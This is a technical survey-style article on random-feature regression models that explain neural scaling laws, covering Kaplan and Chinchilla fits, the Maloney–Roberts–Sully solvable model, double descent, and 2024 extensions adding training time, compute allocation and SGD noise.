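# Solvable random-feature models of neural scaling laws

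## Scaling laws and random features before 2022

A neural scaling law is an empirical power law that relates a neural network's test loss (its average error on data outside the training set) to the model's size, the amount of training data or the amount of training computation. On logarithmic axes such a law is a straight line, and for language models the line stays straight over several orders of magnitude. Engineers use these laws to forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. The laws came without an explanation, and nothing in the definition of a neural network obviously implies a power law or a particular exponent.

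One line of theory tries to explain neural scaling laws using linear regression on random features of the data, a model simple enough to solve exactly in the limit of large size. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) started this line of work, but most of its ingredients were older, and the later models are hard to follow without them.

### The empirical laws

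Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss fell as $N^{-0.076}$ with the number of parameters $N$ when data was ample, as $D^{-0.095}$ with the number of tokens $D$ when the model was large enough, and as $C^{-0.050}$ with compute $C$ when compute was allocated efficiently. For a transformer, $C$ is about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. These exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95.

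A single formula covers both $N$ and $D$:

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $\alpha_N=0.076$, $\alpha_D=0.095$, and the fitted constants are $N_c\approx 8.8\times10^{13}$ and $D_c\approx 5.4\times10^{13}$. If $D$ grows without limit while $N$ stays fixed, the second term vanishes and the loss plateaus at $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$. $N$ is then called the bottleneck, because it sets the plateau. Likewise, $D$ is the bottleneck when $N$ grows without limit and $D$ stays fixed.

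For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of about 2.43 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). This loss is limited mainly by model size, since unlimited data would lower it only to 2.38, while a model ten times larger trained on the same data would reach 2.19.

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed compute budget, and concluded that $N$ should grow as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ only as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, one would train a model more than five times larger on less than twice the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

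$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the entropy of text, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Minimising the sum with $6ND=C$ fixed gives $N\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close, parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Three ways of estimating the exponent of $C$ gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

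As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) on the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan partly to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is worse than the loss of a run whose schedule ends at that point, so short training looked less useful than it is. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

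The allocation rule has held up since, with qualifications. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter survives sizeable errors in the parameter counts, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers deliberately go far past it to get small models that are cheap to run. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that the additive formula errs by several percent when $N$ and $D$ are badly out of balance, because the two interact. As for the exponents, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted two large sets of runs well with $\alpha=\beta=1/3$, which makes the reducible loss $L-E$ fall as $C^{-1/6}$; they attribute these values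 to the architecture rather than to the data, contrary to the theory that follows. (Part of the distance from Kaplan's much smaller exponents is bookkeeping: Kaplan's formula has no floor $E$, and subtracting a floor steepens the curve.)

### Regression on random features

Suppose each input $x$ comes with a list of $N$ numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and the task is to predict a target $y$ by a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(x)$. Linear regression with a ridge penalty picks the weights that minimise

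$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(y_i-w\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2+\gamma\,\|w\|^2$$

over $D$ training samples. The penalty $\gamma$ discourages large weights. It matters most when there are more weights than samples, since infinitely many choices of $w$ then fit the data perfectly; as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero (the "ridgeless" limit) the procedure selects the smallest of them. The minimum has a closed form, $w=(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\gamma I)^{-1}\Phi y$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors of the samples. This is what makes the model solvable: the test loss becomes a question about the inverse of a random matrix.

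The answer depends on how the data vary. The covariance matrix of a set of features describes how strongly each pair varies together. Its eigenvectors, called modes, are directions along which the data vary without correlation, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along those directions. The ordered list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. In photographs, for example, the leading modes capture broad differences between light and dark, and later modes capture fine detail.

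In plain linear regression, the number of weights equals the dimension of the data, so one cannot study a larger model on the same data. A random-feature model lets the two numbers differ. The data have $M$ underlying, or latent, coordinates $\psi(x)$. A fixed random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns mixes them into $N$ features, $\phi(x)=\mathbf{A}\psi(x)$ (some versions then apply a nonlinear function). Training adjusts only the $N$ weights on these features. When $N$ is smaller than $M$, the model may be unable to express the whole target, and adding features reduces the part it misses.

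### Why a wide network can reduce to this

A neural network $f(x;\theta)$ is a nonlinear function of its parameters $\theta$. Near the random starting point $\theta_0$, however, a first-order expansion gives

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ depends only on the input and the starting point, so training does not change it. If the parameters barely move, which is called the lazy or kernel regime, training the network amounts to linear regression with the gradient's components as features, one per parameter. These features are random because $\theta_0$ is random.

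The parameters of a very wide network barely move during training, roughly because there are so many that each needs to shift only a little for the output to change a lot. Regression depends on its features only through their inner products, and for these gradient features the inner product $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$ is called the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the layers grow infinitely wide, this kernel tends to a non-random function and stays constant throughout training. They also showed that with squared-error loss, the error along mode $k$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_k t}$ with training time $t$, so the network fits the modes with large eigenvalues first.

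Increasing a network's width is one of several ways to make its training lazy. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) multiplied a model's output by a large factor $s$ and proved that, if the output starts at zero, the parameters move only by an amount of order $1/s$. Almost any smooth model can therefore be made lazy. They noted that a linearised two-layer network is exactly a random-feature model. They also found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse as training became lazier, and they doubted that laziness explains the practical success of deep learning. A theory built on fixed features leaves out feature learning, the change of internal features to suit the task.

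The gradients of a finite-width network span only some combinations of the full set of modes $\psi_k$ that an infinitely wide network has. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) added training time and compute to the theory in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They interpreted the random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ as the map from the modes of the infinite network to the features of a finite one, and gave it independent random entries to make the model tractable. For a real network, the form of this matrix is generally unknown.

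### Two exponents and the unlearned modes

Write the target as a sum over modes, $y=\sum_k w^*_k\psi_k(x)$. Mode $k$ then contributes $(w^*_k)^2\lambda_k$ to the variance of the target. The central assumption is that two quantities fall off as powers of $k$:

$$\lambda_k\propto k^{-b},\qquad (w^*_k)^2\lambda_k\propto k^{-a}.$$

The spectral exponent $b$ depends only on the inputs, while the task exponent $a$ also depends on the target. If the target weights every mode equally, $a=b$, and if it gives more weight to the leading modes, $a$ is larger. Both exponents must exceed 1 for the total variance to stay finite as $M$ grows.

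Now suppose a model has learned the first $K$ modes perfectly and the rest not at all. Its loss is the variance of the target in the modes it has missed:

$$L\approx\sum_{k>K}k^{-a}\approx\int_K^{\infty}k^{-a}\,dk=\frac{K^{-(a-1)}}{a-1}.$$

So a power law in the data becomes a power law in the loss, with exponent $a-1$. With $a=2$, the sum is 0.0952 for $K=10$ and 0.00995 for $K=100$, so ten times as many modes cut the loss about tenfold. With $a=1.1$, the same increase in modes cuts the loss by only a fifth, and halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many modes. Slopes as shallow as Kaplan's would correspond to values of $a$ barely above 1, if the argument for squared error also holds for cross-entropy.

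$K$ is roughly the smaller of $N$ and $D$, because $D$ samples supply $D$ equations and can determine about $D$ modes, while a model with $N$ features can represent about $N$. The plateaus follow directly. With $a=2$, $N=100$ and $D=1{,}000$, the loss is near 0.01 and more data will barely reduce it, whereas raising $N$ to 1,000 lowers it to about 0.001. The argument also implies equal exponents for model size and data, which agrees with Liu and Gore's fits but not quite with Kaplan's.

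Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, tested the heuristic for data scaling directly. They ran kernel regression on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), reducing each to a two-way classification. The error fell as about $D^{-0.4}$ on MNIST and $D^{-0.1}$ on CIFAR-10. Without fitting the learning curves, they also estimated $a$ by finding the kernel's modes on each collection and measuring how the labels spread across them. This gave $a=1.36$ for MNIST and $a=1.07$ for CIFAR-10, which predict exponents of 0.36 and 0.07. The test covered only two image sets, and the prediction for CIFAR-10 is nearly a third too low.

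Real regression has no sharp line between learned and unlearned modes. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, worked out the soft version. Up to a factor common to all modes, and after some rearrangement, their average error in mode $k$ is

$$E_k\propto\frac{(w^*_k)^2\lambda_k}{(1+\lambda_k/\kappa)^2},\qquad\text{with }\kappa\text{ fixed by}\quad D=\frac{\gamma}{\kappa}+\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}.$$

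The quantity $\kappa$ acts as a threshold on the eigenvalues. By the first formula, a mode whose eigenvalue is ten times $\kappa$ retains under 1% of its variance as error, and a mode whose eigenvalue is a tenth of $\kappa$ retains 83%. Without a ridge, the sum on the right roughly counts the modes above the threshold, so $D$ samples lower $\kappa$ to about the $D$-th eigenvalue, as assumed in the heuristic. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics and is not a full proof, but its curves closely matched simulations, including those of a trained two-layer network 10,000 units wide.

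The soft version also shows where the simple rule fails. The ridgeless loss falls as $D^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}$, with the exponent capped at $2b$ because the leading modes retain small errors that shrink as $\kappa^2$, or $D^{-2b}$. If the target is concentrated heavily enough in those modes, these errors exceed the loss from the missing tail. Spigler and colleagues had proved an equivalent formula for data on a regular lattice. When $a=b$, the cap never applies. A fixed ridge slows the decay more. The term $\gamma/\kappa$ dominates, the number of learned modes grows only as $D^{1/b}$, and the exponent shrinks by a factor of $b$. With $a=b=2$, the loss falls as $D^{-1/2}$ instead of $D^{-1}$.

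These earlier results concerned data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) added model size by studying a student that learns from $N$ random combinations of its teacher's features. For a spectrum $\lambda_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and random target weights, which means $a=b=1+\alpha$, the loss scales as $N^{-\alpha}$ when data are unlimited and as $D^{-\alpha}$ when features are unlimited. The exponents agree because projecting onto random features and projecting onto random training points play symmetric roles in the mathematics.

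They called this scaling resolution-limited and also described a variance-limited kind. When $N$ is fixed and $D$ grows far beyond it, the loss approaches a plateau. The excess over the plateau shrinks as $1/D$ regardless of the data, because averages over $D$ samples fluctuate with a variance of order $1/D$. In linear models the same holds with $N$ and $D$ exchanged. The two kinds occur together, and *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) emphasises that the bottleneck resource always shows the resolution-limited exponent and the other resources show the variance-limited one.

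In experiments with deep networks, Bahri and colleagues measured variance-limited exponents close to 1 across several architectures and datasets. The resolution-limited exponent depended on the data, and adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader groups did not change it. This is a little surprising if $a$ is a property of the task, and it suggests that merging classes hardly alters how the target is spread across the modes.

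Their formulas for the resolution-limited regime assumed that one of the two resources was effectively infinite. Maloney and colleagues later solved for the loss with $N$, $D$ and $M$ all finite.

### Notation

The later papers write the same two power laws with different symbols. For example, *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) uses $\alpha$ for the exponent of the modes' standard deviations and $\beta$ for the exponent of the target's weights, so both exponents double when converted to variances. These symbols are unrelated to the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the Chinchilla formula.

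| Work | Model size | Samples | Latent dimension | In terms of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maloney and colleagues | $N$ | $T$ | $M$ | $a=b=1+\alpha$ |
| *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* | $d$ | fresh data at every step | $v$ | $b=2\alpha$, $a=2\alpha+2\beta$ |
| Bordelon and colleagues (2024) | $N$ | $P$ | $M$ | $a$ and $b$ as here |

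## 2022: the model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully

### Power laws in images and text

Maloney and colleagues began with the spectra of two real datasets, CIFAR-10 and WikiText. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they turned into vectors of 768 numbers using the language model GPT-2. In both datasets, the spectrum followed a power law $\lambda_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, then dropped steeply towards zero. $D$ samples give at most $D$ nonzero eigenvalues, so adding samples moved the drop further out and lengthened the power law until $D$ reached the number of inputs. Keeping more of the inputs while holding $D$ fixed also lengthened it.

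The raw pixels of CIFAR-10 give only 3,072 eigenvalues, however many of the 50,000 training images one uses. A longer power law requires more features, computed from the same pixels. A random linear map alone adds no nonzero eigenvalues, because linear combinations of 3,072 numbers span at most 3,072 directions. When Maloney and colleagues applied a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) after the linear map, the power law grew longer, up to a limit set by the smaller of $N$ and $D$, and its slope became slightly shallower.

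This gave them the property to reproduce: a power-law spectrum whose useful length is the smaller of $N$ and $D$.

### Building the model

A nonlinear map from a small input space to a larger feature space is hard to analyse, so Maloney and colleagues replaced it with a linear map from an even larger latent space down to the feature space. The construction has five steps.

1. Draw $M$ latent features for each sample from a Gaussian distribution, with variances $\lambda_k=\lambda_1k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. $M$ is larger than both $N$ and $D$.
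2. Make the label a weighted sum of all $M$ latent features, with random weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/M$.
3. Form $N$ random linear combinations of the latent features. The model has access only to these.
4. Fit the labels of $D$ training samples by ridge regression, using the closed-form solution.
5. Measure the test loss, which is half the mean squared error on fresh samples.

The label weights all have the same variance, so $a=b=1+\alpha$. Every latent feature affects the label, so there is more to learn until $N$ or $D$ reaches $M$. Maloney, Roberts and Sully chose this to imitate the training of language models on raw text. The closed-form solution corresponds to training until convergence, so the model has no compute limit. It also has no feature learning, which they thought was probably not essential to scaling laws.

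### Averaging with planar diagrams

The aim is to average the test loss over the random samples, feature weights and label weights. The difficulty is the inverse matrix in the regression formula, $(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\gamma I)^{-1}$, which Maloney and colleagues expanded in powers of $\Phi\Phi^{\top}/\gamma$. With the feature weights held fixed, each term is a product of Gaussian numbers. The standard way to average such a product is to pair up the factors in every possible way, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add the results. The number of pairings grows quickly, reaching 945 for the fifth-order term, which has ten factors.

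Physicists organise such sums with drawings in which the factors sit on a line and an arc joins each pair. Every closed loop in a drawing contributes a factor proportional to $N$ or $D$, and drawings with crossing arcs have fewer loops. At second order there are three pairings. The two without crossings grow as $D^2$ and $ND$, while the crossed one grows only as $D$. For large $N$ and $D$ one can therefore keep only the drawings without crossings, called planar, which at fifth order number 42 out of 945.

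The planar series is still infinite, but each arc in a planar drawing has a smaller planar drawing of the same kind under it. Maloney and colleagues could therefore write the sum of the series in terms of itself and solve the resulting equation instead of adding up terms. They did this first for the average over samples and then for the average over feature weights. In simulations, the terms they dropped mattered only when $N$ or $D$ was about ten or less.

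The diagrams are convenient but not necessary. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* derives results of this kind in a few lines using free probability, a theory of large random matrices. In this derivation, the randomness of the samples and features is equivalent to rescaling the ridge parameter. The paper also extends the analysis to more general datasets.

### The loss without a ridge

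Write $K$ for the smaller of $N$ and $D$, and $J$ for the larger. With both below $M$ and the ridge shrunk to zero, the average loss is

$$L=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2M}\cdot\frac{K\kappa}{1-K/J},\qquad\text{where }\kappa\text{ solves}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}=K.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the same eigenvalue threshold as in kernel regression, with $K$ in place of $D$. The numerator $K\kappa$ measures the latent variance that the model does not capture, because it has too few features if $N<D$ or too few samples if $D<N$. On a power-law spectrum, $\kappa$ falls as $K^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so $K\kappa$ falls as $K^{-\alpha}$, which is the scaling law. For $\alpha=1$ and very large $M$, $K\kappa$ is $(\pi^2/4)\lambda_1/K$. The rough argument, which assumes a sharp line between learned and unlearned modes, gives $\lambda_1/K$, so the gradual transition between them makes the loss about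 2.5 times larger but does not change the exponent.

When $J$ is much larger than $K$, the denominator is close to 1, which gives the plateau. When $N=D$, the denominator vanishes and the loss diverges, because the model has exactly as many weights as training equations and fitting every equation takes enormous weights. This happens even though the labels contain no noise, because the part of the target that the features cannot express has the same effect as noise.

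Exchanging $N$ and $D$ leaves the loss unchanged. The training features form an $N\times D$ matrix, the product of an $N\times M$ matrix of feature weights and an $M\times D$ matrix of latent data. Both factors are random Gaussian matrices, and transposing the product swaps their roles. Maloney and colleagues used this symmetry to derive the answer for $N>D$ from the answer for $N<D$. Label noise breaks the symmetry because it is added to the samples, with no equivalent noise for the features.

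### The loss at the best ridge

A positive ridge removes the divergence. Maloney and colleagues had no formula for the best ridge, so they searched for it numerically in simulations and fitted the resulting losses with

$$L\approx L_0\left[\left(\frac1N+\frac1D\right)^{\alpha}-\left(\frac1M\right)^{\alpha}\right],\qquad N,D\le M.$$

The constant $L_0$ comes from the ridgeless solution. Without the last term, this is Kaplan's joint formula with equal exponents, which fits the simulated losses well while $N$ and $D$ are far below $M$. Closer to $M$, the losses drop below its predictions, and the last term is needed.

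With $\alpha=1$, $N=D=1{,}000$ and $M=6{,}000$, the bracket is $0.001+0.001-0.000167=0.001833$. Doubling $D$ alone cuts it by about 27%, to 0.001333. Doubling both $N$ and $D$ cuts it by about 55%, to 0.000833. Even a sixfold increase in $D$, with $N$ still at 1,000, cuts the loss by only about 45%.

Maloney and colleagues concluded that $N$ should grow in step with $D$, so that neither becomes the bottleneck. Their model doesn't specify how much of a limited resource, such as compute, each feature or sample uses, so it cannot give the best ratio of features to samples. It does imply that the ratio should stay constant if those amounts are fixed. Minimising $1/N+1/D$ for a given total of the resource then gives the same $N/D$ whatever the total. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same rule for language models by experiment, although Maloney and colleagues warned that their argument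 might not apply to networks that learn features.

The formula also changes our understanding of double descent. In the ridgeless model with $D$ fixed, the test loss falls as $N$ grows, diverges at $N=D$ and then falls again. For $\alpha=1$ and very large $M$, the first minimum is at $N=D/2$, and the loss falls below that minimum only once $N$ exceeds $4D/3$. Such curves had drawn attention to models with far more parameters than samples, because the loss eventually gets lower in the second descent than in the first.

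With the best ridge, the loss falls throughout, with no peak. The ridge matters mostly near the peak in the ridgeless loss. For $N=1{,}000$ and $M=6{,}000$, the ridgeless loss is more than five times the best-ridge loss at $D=1{,}100$, about 30% above it at $D=2{,}000$ and only about 4% above it at $D=5{,}000$. Maloney and colleagues therefore called double descent an artefact of poor regularisation around $N=D$. They interpreted the slow improvement of very large models on a fixed dataset as the approach to the plateau, and argued that the region near $N=D$, properly regularised, is the one that matters in practice.

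### Zhang's solution for any ridge

The best-ridge formula was an empirical fit until Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, summed the planar diagrams for every value of the ridge. The full solution reduces to the 2022 result as the ridge goes to zero, and it keeps the symmetry between $N$ and $D$ at any ridge. Zhang explained that the symmetry holds because exchanging the lines for features with the lines for samples leaves the set of diagrams unchanged.

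For $M$ much larger than $N$ and $D$, minimising the solution over the ridge gives

$$L\propto c\left(\frac1N+\frac1D\right)^{\alpha},$$

where the correction $c$ depends only on $\alpha$ and the ratio $N/D$. It equals 1 when $\alpha=1$, so the guess of 2022 was right in that case, and it approaches 1 when $N$ and $D$ are far apart. The largest departures come near $N=D$. By Zhang's formula $c$ is about 0.72 there for $\alpha=2$ and about 1.09 for $\alpha=0.5$. The simple rule can thus be off by a quarter or more in the region that Maloney and colleagues recommended, though the exponent survives, because $c$ stays constant when $N$ and $D$ grow in proportion. Zhang's approximation does not cover the $(1/M)^\alpha$ term, which remains a fit.

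The best ridge varies as $(1/N+1/D)^{\alpha-1}$, again with a correction that depends on $N/D$. When $N$ and $D$ both double, it halves for $\alpha=2$, stays the same for $\alpha=1$, and grows by about 41% for $\alpha=0.5$. If real networks followed such a rule, engineers could tune the ridge on a small model and extrapolate. A ridge a hundred times too large raises the loss at every $N$, whereas one a hundred times too small does little harm except near $N=D$, where part of the double-descent peak comes back.

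### Latent dimension and the end of scaling

The sum that determines $\kappa$ has $M$ terms, each less than 1 when $\kappa$ is positive, so it can equal $K$ only if $K<M$. As $K$ approaches $M$, the threshold $\kappa$ must fall to zero, and the loss falls to zero with it. In a model with very many features, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1-D/M$ as $D$ approaches $M$. It reaches zero at $D=M$, where the samples determine all the latent weights. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve follows the power law until it drops steeply near $D=M$.

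Label noise replaces the cliff with a gentler change. Once $N$ and $D$ both exceed $M$, the remaining loss comes from the noise and eventually falls as $1/D$, whatever the spectrum. This is faster than the old power law if $\alpha<1$ and slower if $\alpha>1$. Maloney and colleagues knew of no sign of the cliff or the gentler change in language models, and proposed fitting the formula with $M$ to larger models to measure the latent dimension of text. The $1/D$ law requires noise to be independent from sample to sample, and they doubted whether this is the right assumption for text.

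$M$ differs from the intrinsic dimension that some other theories of scaling laws use. Intrinsic dimension can be estimated from how the typical distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the number of samples $D$ grows, since in $d$ dimensions this distance falls as $D^{-1/d}$. In simulated latent data it fell roughly as $D^{-\alpha/12}$, which corresponds to $d=12/\alpha$, and changing $M$ made no difference. By this measure, data with thousands of latent features and $\alpha=1$ are about twelve-dimensional. The variances fall steeply, so most of the variation lies in a few directions, but the many weak directions still hold information about the label, and learning them one after another produces the scaling law.

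The model produces scaling laws only when the data have a power-law spectrum. If all $M$ latent variances are equal, the equation for $\kappa$ gives $K\kappa\propto M-K$, which is linear in $K$. When the other resource is plentiful, raising $K$ from 1% to 2% of $M$ then cuts the loss by only about 1%, whereas a power-law spectrum with $\alpha=1$ would halve it. Scaling laws are in this sense not universal, and the dataset determines the exponent.

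### The test that the data model failed

The model's features are linear combinations of a large set of latent features, whereas a real network computes nonlinear features from a limited input. Maloney and colleagues checked whether their synthetic data could also serve as that input. They took 784 random combinations of the latent features, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, and passed them through a random ReLU layer before the regression.

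As hoped, the spectrum's power law extended well past 784 eigenvalues with more samples, just as it did for MNIST. But in a direct comparison using a layer 20,000 units wide, the loss on the synthetic data stalled once $D$ passed 784. On MNIST, where the task was to tell 7s from 9s, the loss kept falling as a power law until all of the roughly 12,000 available training images were used.

Their explanation is that compressing the latent features into 784 numbers discards information that the label depends on. The ReLU layer makes new features, but nothing makes these line up with the lost directions. No network could have done better, because the synthetic inputs and labels are jointly Gaussian. The best possible prediction for such variables is linear, and ordinary regression on the 784 inputs already finds it when $D$ is large. An MNIST image, by contrast, contains nearly all the information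 needed to identify its digit, but linear regression on the pixels cannot fully extract it.

The 2022 account began from the observation that nonlinear layers lengthen the spectrum. A longer spectrum helps only if some of the target's variance lies along the added modes. This is true by construction in the model, because the labels depend on every latent feature and the random features draw on all of them. The model does not explain why natural data have the same property, which is a serious gap in the account.

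### What a nonlinear layer does to the spectrum

The narrower question of why the power law survives a nonlinear layer at all now has a partial answer. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, considered Gaussian data with spectral exponent $b>1$, passed through a random linear map to $N$ units and then through a polynomial of degree $p$. They proved that the eigenvalues of the resulting features satisfy

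$$\lambda_k\asymp\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(k+1)}{k}\right)^{b},$$

where the sign $\asymp$ means equality up to constant factors. The result holds for $k$ up to $N$ divided by a power of $\log N$. From there to $k=N$ the eigenvalues still fall as $k^{-b}$, up to logarithmic factors. The layer therefore preserves the exponent exactly and adds only a logarithmic correction.

When $p=2$, the logarithm comes from counting pairs of latent features. Squaring a sum of these features creates products of pairs, and the product of features $i$ and $j$ has a variance of about $(ij)^{-b}$. The number of pairs with $ij\le x$ grows as $x\log x$, so the $k$-th largest variance is of order $(\log k/k)^b$. A layer can also lengthen a power law, because there are many more products than original inputs. Paquette and colleagues note that the spectrum can continue beyond the input dimension.

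The logarithm makes the spectrum look a little flatter than it is. For $p=2$, the local slope at $k=1{,}000$ is about 14% shallower than $b$. This may be why the ReLU layer reduced the exponent that Maloney and colleagues measured. But a ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem of Paquette and colleagues does not cover it, and they have only experiments for ReLU layers and for CIFAR-10. The theorem also covers only the spectrum. They leave the test error for later work, so the theorem does not explain why the loss kept falling on MNIST but stalled on the synthetic data.

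## 2024: adding training time and compute

The 2022 model describes only fully trained weights. In 2024, two groups ran gradient descent on the same kind of random features and calculated the loss at every step. Their results agree for hard targets ($a < b+1$) and differ for easier ones, whose variance lies mostly in the leading modes.

### Learning one mode after another

Bordelon and colleagues started all the weights at zero and trained on $D$ samples by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If features and samples are both unlimited, each mode learns independently, and the loss at time $t$ is

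$$L(t)=\sum_k (w^*_k)^2\lambda_k\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}.$$

Mode $k$ takes a time of order $1/\lambda_k$ to learn, which grows as $k^b$. By time $t$ the model has learned roughly the first $t^{1/b}$ modes, and the variance in the remaining modes is the loss. Together with the two bottlenecks of the fully trained model, this gives

$$L\approx\begin{cases}t^{-(a-1)/b} & \text{if time is the bottleneck,}\\ N^{-(a-1)} & \text{if model size is the bottleneck,}\\ D^{-(a-1)} & \text{if data is the bottleneck,}\end{cases}$$

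as long as the target is not too easy. The exponent for time is smaller by a factor of $b$ because gradient descent moves slowly along directions with little variance. With $a=b=2$, 10,000 steps are enough for about 100 modes, whereas 10,000 samples would determine about 10,000 modes if training ran to the end. Stopping early thus acts much like a fixed ridge.

When $N$ and $D$ are finite, the modes interact. Bordelon and colleagues handled this with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials that replaces many interacting variables with a few averages. The solution is simplest after a Fourier transform, in which high frequencies $\omega$ describe early training and low frequencies describe late training. Mode $k$ then learns at the rate $\lambda_k r_N r_D$ instead of $\lambda_k$, where

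$$r_N=1-\frac1N\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa},\qquad r_D=1-\frac1D\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{i\omega}{r_N r_D}.$$

Each factor equals 1 when its resource is unlimited. A shortage of features or data slows learning, so larger models train faster. As $\omega$ goes to zero, $\kappa$ approaches a positive value, which requires one of the factors to vanish. This happens when the sum reaches the smaller of $N$ and $D$, and this condition is the equation for $\kappa$ in the 2022 model.

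Simulations with $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$ confirmed the bottleneck exponents. The full solution also contains effects that the bottleneck formulas leave out:

- Early in training, the loss of a finite model exceeds that of an infinite one by an amount proportional to $1/N$, whatever the spectrum, and the power $N^{-(a-1)}$ appears only later.
- Ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models with different random features, removes the errors that vary between the models but not those they share, so a single larger model is a better use of the same compute.
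- If training reuses the same samples, the gap between test loss and training loss starts at order $1/D$ and builds up gradually, and larger datasets take longer to overfit.

### Dividing a compute budget

Each step updates $N$ weights, so compute is $C=Nt$ up to a constant. For plentiful data, Bordelon and colleagues approximated the loss by the sum of the time and size terms, $t^{-(a-1)/b}+N^{-(a-1)}$. The best division of a fixed budget keeps the two terms in proportion, which requires $t\propto N^b$. The last of the roughly $N$ modes within the model's reach takes about $N^b$ steps to learn. Substituting into $C=Nt$ gives

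$$N\propto C^{1/(1+b)},\qquad t\propto C^{b/(1+b)},\qquad L\propto C^{-(a-1)/(1+b)}.$$

If $a=b=2$ and compute increases a thousandfold, the optimal model becomes 10 times as large, trains for 100 times as many steps and reaches a tenth of the loss. Using all the extra compute for longer training would leave about 35% of the original loss, and using it all for a larger model would leave about 67%, because each option reduces only one of the two terms in the loss.

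In the fully trained model, $N$ and $D$ have the same exponent and should grow in proportion. In one-pass training, the number of samples is proportional to the number of steps, so data should grow as $N^b$, faster than model size. The steeper the spectrum, the larger the share of extra compute that should go into training time. Hoffmann's three estimates of the exponent of $N$ for language models, between 0.46 and 0.50, would correspond to $b$ between 1 and about 1.17. Kaplan's estimate of 0.73 would imply $b\approx0.37$, for which the total variance of the data is infinite.

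### Noise and distorted features

This rule assumes that SGD noise is negligible, which requires small steps or large batches. Elliot Paquette, Lechao Xiao, Courtney Paquette and Jeffrey Pennington dropped that assumption in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*. They studied one-pass SGD with a constant learning rate and a small fixed batch, so that every step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. The expected loss then obeys

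$$L(t)=F(t)+\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}K(t-1-s)\,L(s).$$

$F$ is the loss under exact gradient descent. The sum adds the effect of noise: step $s$ injects an error proportional to the loss at that moment, and $K$ describes how later training removes it. Replacing the random matrix by a deterministic approximation and keeping the largest contributions gives, for $b>1$ and up to constant factors,

$$L\approx\underbrace{t^{-(a-1)/b}}_{\text{aligned features}}+\underbrace{N^{-1}t^{-(b-1)/b}}_{\text{distorted features}}+\underbrace{N^{-\min(a-1,\,b)}}_{\text{model capacity}}+\underbrace{t^{-(2b-1)/b}}_{\text{SGD noise}}.$$

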